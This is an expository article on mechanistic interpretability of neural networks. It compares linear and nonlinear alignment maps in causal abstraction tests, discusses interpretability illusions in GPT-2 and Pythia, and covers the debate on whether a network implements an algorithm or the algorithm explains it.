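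If we rotate the hidden state and adjust the matrices to match, we get an equivalent transformer of the same form, with the variable in its own coordinates. RMSNorm causes no trouble once its gain is merged into the neighbouring matrices, because a rotation preserves length, which a non-orthogonal linear map would not. After a nonlinear map, the next component would have to start by inverting the map, which transformer components do not do. This is a good reason to treat a rotation as a change of description and a nonlinear map as extra computation, but it is not a reason to expect that a rotation will find every variable.

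### Maps that learn the task

Sutter and colleagues measured how much a nonlinear map can do on its own. They used reversible residual networks, which split an activation into two halves. One small network adds a function of the second half to the first, and another does the same in the other direction. Subtracting these outputs inverts the map, however complicated the networks are.

On the hierarchical equality task, such maps reached an IIA above 80% for the two-equality algorithm in an MLP with random weights, which had not learned the task. Simpler maps reached high accuracy only as the MLP's training progressed.

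The same thing happened with language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads text such as "Anna and Ben found a book. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Anna". The tested algorithm uses one causal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues intervened in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and assigned half of the coordinates to this variable. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

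The largest model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had an IIA near 100% at every checkpoint, even before training. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues write that these results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

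Linear maps succeed on the trained model, which is evidence that a linear subspace can control the variable after training. Their failure on the untrained model is reassuring about the method, but we can't infer from it how networks encode variables, because a model that cannot do the task may have no such variable.

A better test is a network whose algorithm the experimenters know. Sutter and colleagues built some for a task with three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r stand for the statements that the objects in the first, second and third pair are equal. The correct answer is

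(p and q) or (q and r)

which is logically the same as

q and (p or r)

The And-Or-And algorithm has the causal variables "p and q" and "q and r", while And-Or has q and "p or r". The experimenters used interventions during training to make each network store the variables of one algorithm in fixed neurons of the second layer. They then tested both algorithms on each network. The table gives the approximate IIA. An intervention with no effect would score 50%.

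| Built into the network | Tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm in both cases when it used linear maps, but could hardly distinguish the two algorithms when it used nonlinear maps. This is the clearest evidence that restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative. However, these networks store each variable in its own neurons, which is the easiest encoding for a linear map to find. For a harder test, the experimenters could use the same training method but assign the variables to coordinates of a fixed nonlinear map instead of fixed neurons, forcing the network to encode them nonlinearly. This would show how often a linear search rejects the right algorithm.

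### How a linear swap can mislead

Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own task accuracy, so linear maps too can supply something the network lacks. The projection P can do this by picking up information from a direction that no later component reads and writing it along a direction that later components read but whose value is normally constant.

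Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h_2 + h_3, which equals x. The first hidden neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Now swap the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 between a base x and a source x′. The hidden layer becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The swap works perfectly, yet it leaves the third neuron alone, which is the one that normally carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion.

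The same effect appeared in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Earlier researchers had identified the components that do most of this task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about whether the repeated name came first or second to the last token's residual stream. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 read this information in their queries, attend to the other name and copy it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups and contributes little.

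Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP's neuron activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between texts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the wrong name more likely than the right one. The table shows how far the log-odds in favour of the right name fell and how often the model gave the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means the log-odds favoured the wrong name on average.

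| Swapped part | Fall in log-odds | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without the part W_out ignores | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 128% | 63% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but swapping a single direction within it removed almost half of the log-odds. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that W_out maps to zero was removed. That part cannot influence the model by itself, but the activation along it differs between the two kinds of text, and this difference makes the swap move the activation along the other part. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones,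 so the effect is poor evidence that this MLP had learned anything about the order of names.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, which works as follows:

1. Identify the components that use the variable, in this case the three name movers.
2. Stack their query matrices into one matrix with 3 × 64 = 192 rows.
3. Split the direction into a part that this matrix maps to zero and a part perpendicular to it.
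4. Repeat the swap with the perpendicular part alone.

The part of the DAS direction that the name movers read had 91% of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. Makelov and colleagues also calculated which direction would most strongly shift the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with around 0.03 for two random directions. These comparisons make good practical use of the fact that heads begin with a linear read. But they require knowing which components read the variable, because the query matrices of all later heads together read every direction of the stream.

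Wu and colleagues (2024) objected to calling such subspaces illusions. *Parasite Features* summarizes their reply as saying that the direction that truly encodes a variable need not be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore. For example, suppose a layer stores x as (x, x) and the next component reads only the second entry. Then (1, 1) is the natural direction for x, even though swapping the first entry has no effect. The check above handles this case correctly, because if we remove the ignored part, the swap changes only the second entry and the output still changes from x to x′. An ignored part is a warning sign only if the effect disappears without it.

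Wu and colleagues also argued that whether such a subspace is an illusion depends on how one defines causality. This argument is harder to answer. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third neuron contributes another x. One could therefore say that the network sends x along three paths, two of which cancel, and that the swap changes only one of the three. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation that would exclude this. They consider it unlikely in GPT-2, because strong contributions would have to cancel almost exactly, and the result with random weights supports their view.

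*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the network does use, but for something else. In Pythia-1B, a linear map gave a coordinate through which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The map links a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to an unrelated direction that changes the verb. Plain rotations produced such links much less reliably than maps that also apply an arbitrary invertible matrix to two of the rotated coordinates. If two groups of inputs differ by one unit along one direction, an orthogonal swap can turn this into at most half a unit of movement along a perpendicular direction, while other linear swaps can turn it into any amount. This is an argument for orthogonal maps, although they disturb other variables when a network reads and writes a variable along different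 directions.

The other example is a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. A natural algorithm for addition uses this variable. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it. Yet deleting the plane they used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and similar maps could make the "carry" add amounts other than ten. A plot of the plane also showed the problem. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed only along the other. For a genuine variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, ordinary prompts already lay in the regions that produce their own outputs.

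### Maps as complex as the reading component

Linear maps can thus accept false variables, and they can also miss real ones, since later layers may decode a nonlinear encoding. Researchers faced a similar choice with probes and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never agreed on how complex a probe should be. The architectural bottleneck principle suggests allowing an alignment map as much complexity as the component that reads the activation. This means linear maps for the unembedding and maps with one hidden layer for an MLP layer. One hidden layer is enough to give the exclusive or of two bits its own coordinate.

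Some results from Sutter and colleagues bear on this proposal. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they also tried maps with one and two layers, whose small networks had a hidden size of 64. These maps reached a perfect IIA only as the model's training advanced, so they kept the test from becoming trivial, while the eight-layer map did not. The eight-layer map's advantage is its depth, not its number of neurons. If each layer of the map contains two small networks with 64 hidden units each, eight layers have 1,024 hidden units, a quarter of the number in one of the model's own MLP layers. The model has about twelve layers left after the middle layer, so if we matched the map to the whole remaining network, we would have to allow the eight-layer map, and any untrained model would pass again. The limit therefore has to refer to a single component, which excludes variables that take several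 layers to decode.

Results for the task with three pairs are more encouraging. In networks that learned the task in the ordinary way, linear maps fitted And-Or better, and in later layers their IIA for And-Or-And was close to 50%. By contrast, one-layer reversible maps with a hidden size of only 4 fitted And-Or-And almost perfectly, but one-layer maps of any size never fitted And-Or perfectly in the second layer. Maps with ten layers fitted both. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that these networks first store the variables of And-Or-And linearly and change to a nonlinear encoding later in training, since the IIA of linear maps rose and then fell. If they are right, researchers using linear maps would have chosen the wrong algorithm, but could have found the right one with slightly more flexible maps.

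A map of this kind can still do as much of the algorithm's work as a single component could. A single hidden layer can compute "L equals Y", so the circuit that stores only the left equality and the answer would pass as an implementation of the two-equality algorithm. One component's work is a large share of an algorithm with only two or three steps. An intervention also has to apply the map's inverse, which a reading component never does, and the inverse of a simple map can be complicated. Reversible networks avoid this problem because they make the map and its inverse equally simple.

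### Maps that generalize to new inputs

One could also accept a map of any complexity as long as it works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The main experiments on indirect objects used new sentences for testing, but many of the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still reached perfect IIA, and linear maps did reasonably well.

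A plausible explanation is that an untrained model gives every name an arbitrary code. A flexible map can learn the codes of familiar names, but these do not help it with new ones. The trained model has presumably already compared the names and stored the result in a form that does not depend on which names they are. Requiring generalization therefore ruled out the false result without assuming that encodings are linear. On the trained model, the nonlinear map generalized better than the linear one.

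But showing that a map works on new inputs rules out only maps that depend on the particular training inputs. In the hierarchical equality task, the objects are random lists of numbers, so practically every test input is new. Nonlinear maps still exceeded 80% on an untrained MLP, apparently because they had learned something general about equality. Generalization also doesn't rule out interpretability illusions. Makelov and colleagues tested their misleading MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still worked. The two directions it combines are general features of the model, so testing on new examples doesn't expose the illusion.

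### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains what the network does, two questions that tend to be conflated when choosing a map. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A system implements an algorithm if some map in the class re-describes the system so that groups of its variables correspond to the algorithm's variables and matching interventions on the system and the algorithm have matching effects.

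They allow every invertible map in this definition. Even with a contrived map, an experimenter can work out how to make the system behave as the algorithm predicts, and how to change one variable while leaving the others as they were. If causal explanation is only about control and about what would happen under interventions, such a map is enough. They therefore accept the consequence of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that a large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper, points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one.

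Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required interventions with reversible networks, which would make the theorem less of a practical concern. This seems true only of the algorithm that copies x1, for which the IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. For the other algorithms, the maps could be learned, even on networks with random weights.

On this account, an algorithm is explanatory because it helps us predict behavior we have not yet observed. Such predictions matter because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behavior, usually cannot list every input that belongs to a task, and want to know how the system will change with further training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this with the two-equality algorithm, the same ability should extend to arrows as soon as the child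 can tell "up" from "down". This prediction depends on new inputs reaching the same internal variables as the old ones, which a contrived map gives us no reason to expect.

Linear maps have a modest advantage because a variable that later components can easily read is more likely to be one the network also uses for new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this may partly justify the focus on linear maps. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect researchers to need maps for more complex geometries.

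This suggests a way to compare classes of maps on a trained model. An experimenter could fit a linear and a nonlinear map for the same variable, run the model on altered inputs without intervening, and read the variable's value through each map. If a map has found the variable the model uses, a wrong value should go with a wrong answer. A map that solves the task itself would often give the right value even when the model answers wrongly.
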